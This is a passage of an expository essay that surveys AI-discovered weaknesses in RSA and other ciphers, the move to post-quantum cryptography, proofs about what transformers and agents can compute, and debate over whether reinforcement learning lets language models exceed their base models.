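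An AI system that has read most of the mathematical literature might be especially good at finding such connections. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was also meant to withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a symmetry in the underlying mathematics that experts had missed in two years of examining the scheme. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the work needed to recover a key for the smallest test version fell from about $2^{64}$ operations to $2^{38}$. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's process, and no working product used it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, since the world is in the middle of replacing RSA and can still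 drop a bad candidate easily.

### The findings of November and December 2026

On 6 November Google DeepMind published two results on 1,024-bit RSA, which its AI agents had found with guidance from human experts. One concerns digital signatures. Many standards add fixed data, called padding, to a message before signing it, partly to prevent forgery. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) reports that the agents found that padding stops helping once an attacker controls about half or more of the block that the device signs. In a simulation, they forged one signature for a test key using the equivalent of 391 core-years (years on one processor core). An academic team had needed 1,380 core-years for the same test in September.

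That comparison makes the discovery look more like a new method than it was. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, attributes the speedup mainly to better code and organisation. The attack also needs about 4 billion replies from the signing device, and it doesn't reveal the private key. But factoring the key would take an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years, so anyone who assumed that a forgery needed as much computation as factoring would have overestimated it by a factor of more than a thousand.

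DeepMind's other result is a method for attacking many keys at once. After one shared computation, which takes about as much work as breaking a single key, factoring each additional 1,024-bit key takes about one-thirtieth of the work that earlier bulk methods need. This figure comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has implemented the method. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

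On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, the ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. It cited recent discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (notice quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). In the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged all organisations to do the same. US agencies added that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (EconoTimes, *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and also saw no immediate threat.

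Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop attacks on widely used ciphers. They also moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

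Outsiders can't tell from this how much strength any cipher has lost. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (the other main family of public-key ciphers). The two AI companies have not confirmed this, but they say the weaknesses have always existed. If so, the affected ciphers were never as strong as their official ratings, which reflected only the attacks cryptanalysts had found so far.

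No one has proved that the replacements are hard to break either. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers, unrelated to the withheld findings, on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Three of them support the security of lattice-based ciphers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the fourth gives new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of the standards, but that these attacks would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

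### A cipher that no method can break

One cipher, the one-time pad, does come with a proof that covers every method. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message. To encrypt, the sender adds each letter of the key to a letter of the message, counting A as 0 and starting again from A after Z. With the key QLXD, the message EAST becomes ULPW. But WEST also becomes ULPW with the key YHXD, and every other four-letter message has exactly one key that turns it into ULPW. An eavesdropper who sees ULPW and tries every key will therefore only get a list of every four-letter message.

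Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. If the message has $n$ letters and all $26^n$ keys are equally likely, then the probability of seeing the ciphertext $c$ is $26^{-n}$ whatever the message $m$ was. So $P(c \mid m) = P(c)$, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(m \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid m)\,P(m)}{P(c)} = P(m).$$

Seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability the eavesdropper assigns to each possible message. More computing power, a quantum computer or a better theory of lattices would not help, because the ciphertext holds no information about which message of that length the sender chose.

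The one-time pad's guarantee holds only if the key is random, secret and never reused. In the 1940s Soviet suppliers duplicated some pages of their pads, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages. The pad also doesn't hide a message's length or stop someone from altering it on the way.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so no design can avoid the long key. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte this way must first share a gigabyte of key by some other secure route. RSA lets strangers communicate without any such exchange, so it can never have a proof like Shannon's. The published $N$ determines its two primes, so an attacker with unlimited time can always find them. RSA can be secure only if finding them takes too long, and a proof that no fast algorithm factors every number would also prove that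 P ≠ NP.

### Margins, expiry dates and replaceable algorithms

Without such a proof, engineers plan for the bound to change. The simplest precaution is a margin, and some AI companies put a similar buffer into their safety frameworks. Someone who needs 112 bits of strength can use a 3,072-bit RSA key, rated at 128, and still have that strength if a new method cuts the work of an attack by a factor of 65,000. Each decryption then takes roughly 3.4 times as much work as with a 2,048-bit key. For 256 bits of strength, NIST asks for a 15,360-bit key, which raises that figure to about 400. Such a margin would easily absorb a 30-fold saving like DeepMind's, but not Shor's algorithm. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues calculated in 2017 that an RSA key would need to be about a terabyte long to withstand Shor's algorithm.

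Expiry dates limit how long anyone relies on an estimate. NIST stopped allowing new signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2013, and nobody has yet publicly factored such a key. A 2024 NIST draft would discourage 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and disallow RSA of any length after 2035. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the most sensitive US systems. The drawback of expiry dates is that organisations have to replace equipment that still works.

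An expiry date does nothing for messages that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave a rule for this. If data must stay secret for $x$ years, the switch to a new cipher takes $y$ years and a working attack is $z$ years away, the owner is in trouble when

$$x + y > z.$$

If medical records must stay private for 30 years and the hospital needs five years to switch encryption, the records are safe only if an attack is at least 35 years away. Nobody can estimate that time, $z$, with any confidence for a method that has not been invented.

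The remaining precaution is crypto-agility, which means building systems so that operators can replace the cipher quickly. According to Otto, the December warning drew attention to crypto-agility as the measure of readiness, rather than confidence in any one algorithm. For the same reason, NIST chose a backup in 2025 in case someone breaks the lattice-based standard for exchanging keys. The backup, HQC, is a cipher based on error-correcting codes.

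Engineers can also run two ciphers together, so that an attacker must break both. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, they combined it with an elliptic-curve cipher, and that traffic was not exposed when SIKE was broken in 2022. However, a second cipher means sending more data. Each side sends 32 bytes to agree on a key with the usual elliptic curve, and more than 1,000 bytes with the common version of the lattice standard.

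Being able to replace a cipher also creates a weakness, because the system can often switch to a worse one. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many web servers use 1990s-era 512-bit RSA keys, which the servers still accepted to support old software.

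## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

Cryptographers mostly work without proofs that cover every attack, but theorists have proved limits that hold for every transformer, however it is trained. The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. These theorems cover a single pass through the network, while an agent makes many passes and can use memory and other software. So the theorems alone don't show that AI agents can never be reliable, though critics have used arguments of this kind to claim it.

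A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. It has a fixed number of layers, each of which updates every token's list using the lists that the layer below produced for that token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the network outputs one new token. All the work within a layer can happen at once, but each layer needs the results of the one below. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer text adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. A network with 30 layers therefore does about 30 rounds of work in sequence, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

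### The class TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of on/off inputs and is on if at least $k$ of them are on. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of these gates can solve it with the number of gates growing at most polynomially with the input length $n$ and the number of layers staying fixed.

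They proved that such circuits can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass if each number inside the transformer has at most a constant times $\log n$ bits. This condition is realistic, since $\log_2 n$ is about 20 for a million tokens and real models typically use 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

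The theorem covers every possible setting of the network's weights, but it concerns inputs that grow without limit, so a transformer may still solve a hard problem on inputs of moderate length. Merrill and Sabharwal also noted that their setup doesn't apply when the network reads its own earlier output, as language models do when they write text.

### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups in a row, and someone swaps pairs of cups $n$ times. The input is the list of swaps, and the task is to say where the ball ends up. For $n = 8$, the input could be these swaps, given by position: 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 4, 1 and 2, 2 and 5, 3 and 5, 1 and 4.

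In one pass, the network has no time to go through a long list in order. It can merge neighbouring swaps instead, working on all the pairs at once. It doesn't yet know where the ball is when the later swaps begin, so each merged result has to cover all five cups. Write such a result as five digits, where the first digit is the new position of the cup that was in position 1, and so on. Swapping 1 and 3 and then 2 and 5 gives 35142. The merging takes three rounds:

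- **Round 1:** 35142, 42135, 51342, 42513
- **Round 2:** 15432, 34512
- **Round 3:** 32154

The first digit of the last result is 3, so the ball ends up in position 3.

Each round halves the number of results, so $n$ swaps take about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Merging ten neighbours at a time would take fewer rounds, but the number of rounds would still grow with $n$. The network has a fixed number of layers, so this method fails for long enough lists.

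Other methods exist for fewer cups. With two cups, the order of the swaps doesn't matter. The ball has changed places if the number of swaps is odd, which threshold gates can work out by counting. With three or four cups the order matters, but mathematicians can still break the problem down into counting problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. They can't do this with five cups. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with polynomially many gates and a depth proportional to $\log n$. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes practical tasks with the same structure, such as following the moves of a chess game and working out what a piece of code does.

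So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, one pass cannot follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but nobody has proved it. The result about the cups therefore depends on a hardness hypothesis, as many results depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although the theorem that puts one pass inside TC⁰ needs no assumption.

The assumption isn't necessary if the number of bits is fixed. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer that rounds every result to a fixed number of bits stays within AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates. Theorists have known since the 1980s that such circuits can't tell whether a count is odd or even. If every swap is either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, the ball's final position depends on whether the number of 1-and-2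 swaps was odd. One pass of such a transformer therefore provably can't solve even this restricted version once the list is long enough.

But "long enough" can be very long. If each layer could do one round of merging, ten layers would be enough for 1,024 swaps. The 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, would be enough for 268 million, far more than fit into its input. The theorems therefore can't explain why a particular model fails on a list of a hundred swaps. The more likely reason is that the model didn't learn the merging method in training, which the theorems don't address.

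### One written step per swap

The network can also write down the ball's position after each swap:

| Swap | 1, 3 | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's new position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The network computes each entry from only the previous entry and the next swap, which takes a fixed amount of work however long the list is. The written token re-enters the network at the bottom layer, so the next calculation can use all the layers again. The network makes $n$ passes for $n$ swaps, so the number of sequential steps now grows with the size of the problem.

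Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. A transformer that writes $T$ steps can compute whatever a circuit with $T$ gates can, by computing one gate per step and writing down its output. They also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. With written steps, the networks solved the task. Without them, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 per cent, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. When the training data included the intermediate results as extra targets, networks that had to answer without first writing those results down still mostly guessed.

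*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer's gain from writing out steps depends on how many it may write. If the number of steps grows only with $\log n$, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to $n$, a transformer can do anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading its input once, including following the cups. If it may grow as any polynomial in $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those with polynomial-time algorithms. The proof that they reach all of P uses a slightly idealised transformer, which simulates one step of an ordinary computation with each token it writes.

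He and colleagues tested how much a trained model depends on what it writes. Their small transformers followed rearrangements of every length tested, up to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the written steps before the final answer. Erasing the reasoning lowered open models' accuracy on the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, since the answer was usually still readable in one of them. Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these mathematics tests in principle, so the losses show what the models rely on, but not what they would be unable to do without it.

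Written steps also take computing time, and some tasks need many of them. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved that for three tasks the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. The number that leading models used grew roughly in proportion too, and the models failed when the researchers allowed them fewer. One of the three tasks is to decide whether a list has more ones than zeros, which a single threshold gate can do. The proof still requires many steps for this task because its simplified model of a transformer limits how much information can flow from earlier text to later text. Two reasonable abstractions of the same network therefore give opposite answers about an easy task, so a bound proved in one of them needs checking against real models.

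### The argument that agents must fail

The best-known attempt to turn such limits into a verdict on AI agents came from Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*. In outline, they argue:

1. Given $N$ tokens, a language model does about $N^2 d$ operations, where $d$ is the length of each token's list of numbers. It does this whatever the question is.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, guarantees that such tasks exist.
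3. No system can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires. A model given such a task must therefore answer wrongly, or be right only by accident.

They conclude that a language model "or an LLM-based agent" will unavoidably hallucinate on any task of complexity $n^3$ or higher, where $n$ is less than $N$. They add that one agent can't reliably check another's work on such tasks, since checking the work is often harder than doing it. Their example is the travelling salesperson problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They say an agent would have to compare a route through 20 cities with about $10^{17}$ others to confirm that it is the shortest.

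The third step is certainly true, and so is the theorem in the second. The examples fail because Sikka and Sikka treat the running time of one method as the minimum for the task. For matrix multiplication they use the $n^3$ steps of the schoolbook method, though Strassen's method needs fewer. Their matrix example also falls within their own limit. Two $100 \times 100$ matrices have 20,000 entries, so a prompt that contains them has at least 20,000 tokens and $N^2$ is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method needs one million multiplications. For the 20 cities, a standard method from 1962 builds up the best routes through ever larger groups of cities and needs about 400 million steps, not $10^{17}$. Sikka and Sikka exclude shortcuts when they state the problem, but someone who wants the shortest route can still use them.

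Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it, as with Freivalds' check of a matrix product. Checking a proposed solution to a 3-SAT formula takes only one pass through the formula's clauses.

A bigger limitation is that the figure $N^2 d$ describes one pass over the prompt, while an agent's model makes about $T$ passes to write $T$ tokens. Sikka and Sikka considered this reply and gave two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape the limit. The first is that each pass has the same limited complexity. But every computer works by repeating operations of limited complexity, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that polynomially many passes are enough for all of P. The second is that the allowance of reasoning tokens is often far too small. This is a fair point about cost, but the allowance depends on how much someone is willing to spend, and allowances have grown.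 The Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis produced 14 million tokens.

### Memory, programs and proof checkers

Written steps alone still leave a gap, as Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, showed in September. They fixed one transformer and its precision once and for all, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision grow slowly with the length of the text. Such a transformer can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, however many steps it writes. The sum 1 + 1 + … + 1 has a different answer for each length, but the numbers that mark a token's position eventually repeat, and the influence of single tokens gets rounded to zero. Even with unlimited precision, changing one token in a text of length $n$ changes the output of a network with $L$ layers by at most

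$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends only on the network. This tends to zero, so on very long inputs the network has less and less reason to prefer the right answer to a wrong one.

Qiao and colleagues then proved that an agent doesn't have this limit. Their agent runs in a loop and consists of fixed-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools. For any algorithm, they can construct such an agent to carry it out on inputs of any length. The result depends on the memory being able to grow. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) finds the same for recurrent networks, an older type that reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed amount of information. Tools with a fixed number of internal states add almost nothing to what these networks can compute, but a single very simple tool with unlimited storage lets them carry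 out any algorithm.

In practice, an agent usually takes a shorter route by writing a program. A few lines of code can track the five cups through a million swaps in about a second on an ordinary processor. The model only has to write those lines, so the limit on its own computation no longer matters much for the task.

A proof checker answers the objection about verification. *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up* describes a system from the startup Harmonic that writes its results in Lean, which rejects any proof with a faulty step. Checking a proof this way doesn't require the ability to find it. However, Lean can't check a history essay, or whether the formal statement matches what the user wanted.

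Vishal Sikka accepts much of this. Landymore reports in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that Sikka told Wired of AI agents that "there is no way they can be reliable", but also that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The 2025 paper also allows that several models working together can do more than a single model can. These concessions are hard to reconcile with a theorem that explicitly names agents.

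### What stays bounded

An agent with all these additions is still a computer with limited time and memory. Moving a tower of 64 discs in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes at least $2^{64}-1$ moves, and a machine that listed a billion of them per second would need 585 years. No method can shorten the list, although a short program can work out any single move on request. An agent with $S$ bits of memory in total can be in at most $2^S$ states, so the proofs that an agent can run any algorithm apply only as long as someone keeps adding storage.

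Reliability is also a problem for long chains of steps. Jacobs, in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, reports the engineer Utkarsh Kanwat's argument that errors accumulate too fast for long autonomous tasks. If each step is right with probability $p$ and one mistake ruins the result, $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of success is 37 per cent for 100 steps and 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

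This calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the agent does each step five times and takes the majority answer, and the errors are independent, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 0.004 to 99 per cent. Real errors are not independent, because a model that misreads something once tends to misread it again. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured how well five models caught 346 false figures in another agent's work. The weakest caught 51 per cent and the best 87 per cent. If the agent corrected every error that an 87 per cent checker caught, it would finish the 1,000 steps correctly 27 per cent of the time. The paper calls this ceiling structural, since no amount of reasoning exposes a plausible wrong number if the checker can't see the original data. An agent that can look up the figures or rerun the calculation isn't subject to this limit. The compounding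 of errors is therefore a serious practical bound, but it rests on measured error rates and not on a theorem.

For some questions, no method gives the right answer in every case. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program $H$ could. Then someone could write a program $D$ that takes the text of a program and runs $H$ to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. $D$ then runs forever if $H$ outputs "stops", and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever". When $D$ is given its own text, either output from $H$ is wrong. An agent built from transformers, memory and tools is itself a program, so the proof applies to it whatever methods it invents.

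*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses this kind of reasoning to show that every language model must answer some questions wrongly, but acknowledges that this doesn't explain errors on problems a model could have solved, which are most of the errors people complain about. For example, when OpenAI researchers asked three models for the title of a colleague's dissertation, all three invented one. No theorem about computability rules out a system that looks up the title.

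A system can also decline to answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that always declines never makes a false statement, so the useful measure is how many inputs a system can answer without error. For the stopping problem, no error-free system can answer every input, but any such system can be improved. Suppose $H$ may also answer "don't know", and $D$ stops when it gets that answer. If $H$ always responds and never errs, it has to say "don't know" about $D$, so $D$ stops. Anyone who follows this argument can add that fact to $H$. The improved system has a new $D$ of its own, so the same step can be repeated forever.

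## Can training take a language model beyond its base model?

The theorems about transformers cover every setting of a network's weights, but a trained model has only the setting that its training reached. Some researchers argue that training sets a much lower limit than the architecture does. A language model first learns to predict text, which produces the base model. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. These researchers argue that this second stage only raises the probability of outputs the base model could already produce. If they are right, no amount of reinforcement learning will give a model a method that its base model could not have found.

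In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual technique for mathematics and programming, the model writes several answers to each problem, often eight, and a program checks them. Training then makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) explains that training can reinforce a correct line of reasoning only if the model samples it. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, eight tries have only a 0.8 per cent chance of including a success, and even 20 rounds of eight tries have an 85 per cent chance of giving the training nothing to reinforce.

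The claim that a model "could already produce" an answer is meaningful only if it refers to answers that turn up in a feasible number of tries. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. Strictly speaking, it could therefore produce any text of finite length, including every proof anyone will ever write.

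### Counting successes over many tries

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds on 0.1 per cent of its tries has a pass@1 of 0.1 per cent, but its pass@1,024 is $1 - 0.999^{1024}$, or about 64 per cent.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

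$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@3 is 53 per cent. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula would give 49 per cent, and this shortcut underestimates pass@3 on average.

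A test score is the average of pass@k over many problems, and training can raise this average for small $k$ while lowering it for large $k$. On a test with two problems, for example, a base model might solve the first on 30 per cent of its tries and the second on 1 per cent. After training, it might solve the first on 90 per cent and the second never. Its average pass@1 would have risen from 15.5 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@1,024 would have fallen from almost 100 per cent to 50.

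### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in nearly every comparison they made. For mathematics, they compared four base models with versions that others had trained by RLVR. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in three sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. They used six test sets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems. They also made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics with pictures, although those starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

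With one try per problem, the trained models solved more problems than their base models. As the number of tries, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On a test set called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 kept falling.

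Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems to check whether the base models were just guessing, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. For 24 of 25 arithmetic problems and 5 of 6 competition problems, at least one of the base model's correct answers came with valid reasoning. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because an answer had to pass a whole set of tests.

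They also claim that the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. The trained model's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the more typical of its own answers. This result fits the claim, but it covers only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

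Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped only slightly. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, did better. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model's curve at every $k$ that Yue and colleagues plotted, so a network of that size is capable of more than its base model showed. The bound they found is therefore empirical and specific to RLVR as people practised it in early 2025.

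### Problems gained and problems lost

One reply was that the training had been too short. In ProRL, an Nvidia project, a team led by Mingjie Liu ran reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with several measures to keep its answers varied. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu's team argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model.

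Wu and colleagues, including Liu, then checked this question by question. They gave 3,404 questions to two ProRL models and their starting model, mostly allowing 1,024 to 16,384 tries at each. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. Every other trained model they tested also lost more questions than it gained, though both numbers were small for the 14-billion-parameter models.

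The result depended heavily on the task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the success rate with one try from 12 to 96 per cent, but with 2,048 tries both ProRL and the base model solved everything. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one try and the base model scored 4 per cent, but with 1,024 tries ProRL scored 30 per cent and the base model scored 40. On a few other tasks, ProRL still did better than the base model at the largest number of tries shown.

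These counts can't fully separate a new ability from a rare one that training has made common. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The base model may therefore have a small chance of solving some of the 48 questions counted as gains, and ProRL may have a small chance of solving some of the 175 counted as losses.

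Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why losses could outnumber gains even if a model is learning new things. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its success rate is probably near one in eight. The chance of it failing 256 times in a row is then about $10^{-15}$, so pass@256 on that problem has almost no room to rise. Further training on the problem still favours the solutions that the model already samples most, at the expense of rarer ones. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on two test sets only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

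They then trained a model only on problems for which all eight answers had been wrong, and on two hard test sets its pass@256 rose above the base model's. This is surprising if reward can only strengthen answers that the model samples. But penalising the wrong answers makes everything else more likely, including correct answers that the model has not yet tried. A fuller version of their method, which gives most of the weight to problems the model rarely or never solves, produced these values of pass@256 (in per cent):

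| Test set | Base model | Standard RLVR | Weighted towards unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The new method avoids the losses, but it clearly beats the base model only on AIME 2025, where the ten-point gain amounts to three of 30 problems. Chen and colleagues used one training set and 7-billion-parameter models, and do not know whether the result holds for larger models. Still, the result counts against the strong version of the bound, which some researchers continue to defend. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), ordinary RLVR can only "exploit, preserve, or collapse what the base distribution already contains".

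### Tasks where the base model always fails

The dispute is hard to settle with standard test sets because nobody knows exactly what a base model learned from its training text. Several groups therefore invented their own tasks.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses families of programming problems that the starting model never solved. On some of them, reinforcement learning earned almost no reward for a long time, and then the success rate rose sharply. This worked because training began with partial credit for each test a program passed, whereas an all-or-nothing reward gave the model nothing to learn from. (Thompson's first search for a tone detector had failed for a similar reason.) This is the clearest evidence against the bound, though it depended on having a way to score partly correct answers.

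The trained model could also combine what it had learned. Some problems required a program that simulates objects bouncing inside a box. After learning to handle a rotating box and a moving box separately, the model could write a simulation of a box that did both. Its success rate on such unseen combinations rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 per cent. But the rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding paths that repeat perfectly.

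In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues studied combination on its own by testing whether a model that knew single functions could learn to apply one to the result of another. They invented 24 functions that each change a string of letters in a fixed way, so they could be sure which combinations the model had seen. They concluded that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same functions and also found large gains on combinations the model had not seen.

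The effect carries over to ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes models trained on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent after the same kind of training on single problems. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 80 per cent, compared with 70 per cent. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to build expressions with shapes they had not seen in training, although some lopsided shapes remained hard.

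Other experiments found little or no improvement beyond the base model. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each, but mostly failed problems that needed both. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model whose earlier training contained only single operations scored 0 per cent on problems that combined them, and reinforcement learning didn't help.

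Most of this conflict seems to come from differences in the tasks and training data. The *OMEGA* models were not trained on tasks that combine skills during reinforcement learning, while the *Composition-RL* models were. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but that training on single skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them. The kind of combination probably matters too. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that its models did better than *OMEGA*'s because merging two pieces of a simulation is easier than inventing a new step in an argument.

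The result also depends on whether the model has combined steps before. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of small algebra problems. When the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning achieved nothing, even though the model knew every step. The paper notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that a general-purpose language model has seen people combine steps in millions of texts, so it already does so occasionally by chance.

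The choice of metric explains part of the disagreement, since a model can learn to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others, while pass@k measures only the net change. Training length explains less of it. ProRL's long run still lost more than it gained, and in the run by Chen and colleagues most of the harm came late. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, however, success came only after a long wait, so someone who stopped early would have reported a failure.

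*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the whole solution is $0.6^{20}$, about 1 in 27,000, so even with 1,024 tries it has less than a 4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If training on easier problems raises the rate per step to 95 per cent, a single try has a 36 per cent chance of success. One could say that training has only sharpened existing skills, since the model has learned no new kind of step. But anyone who relied on the base model's record to judge whether the system could solve the problem would have been badly misled.

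### Move 37

Reinforcement learning had a reputation for discovery before anyone applied it to language models, largely because of Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, playing move 37 on a part of the board where professionals did not expect it. One of AlphaGo's networks had learned from human games to predict human moves, and it estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play that move. AlphaGo played it anyway because it also searched ahead and used a second network to estimate who was winning in the positions it reached.

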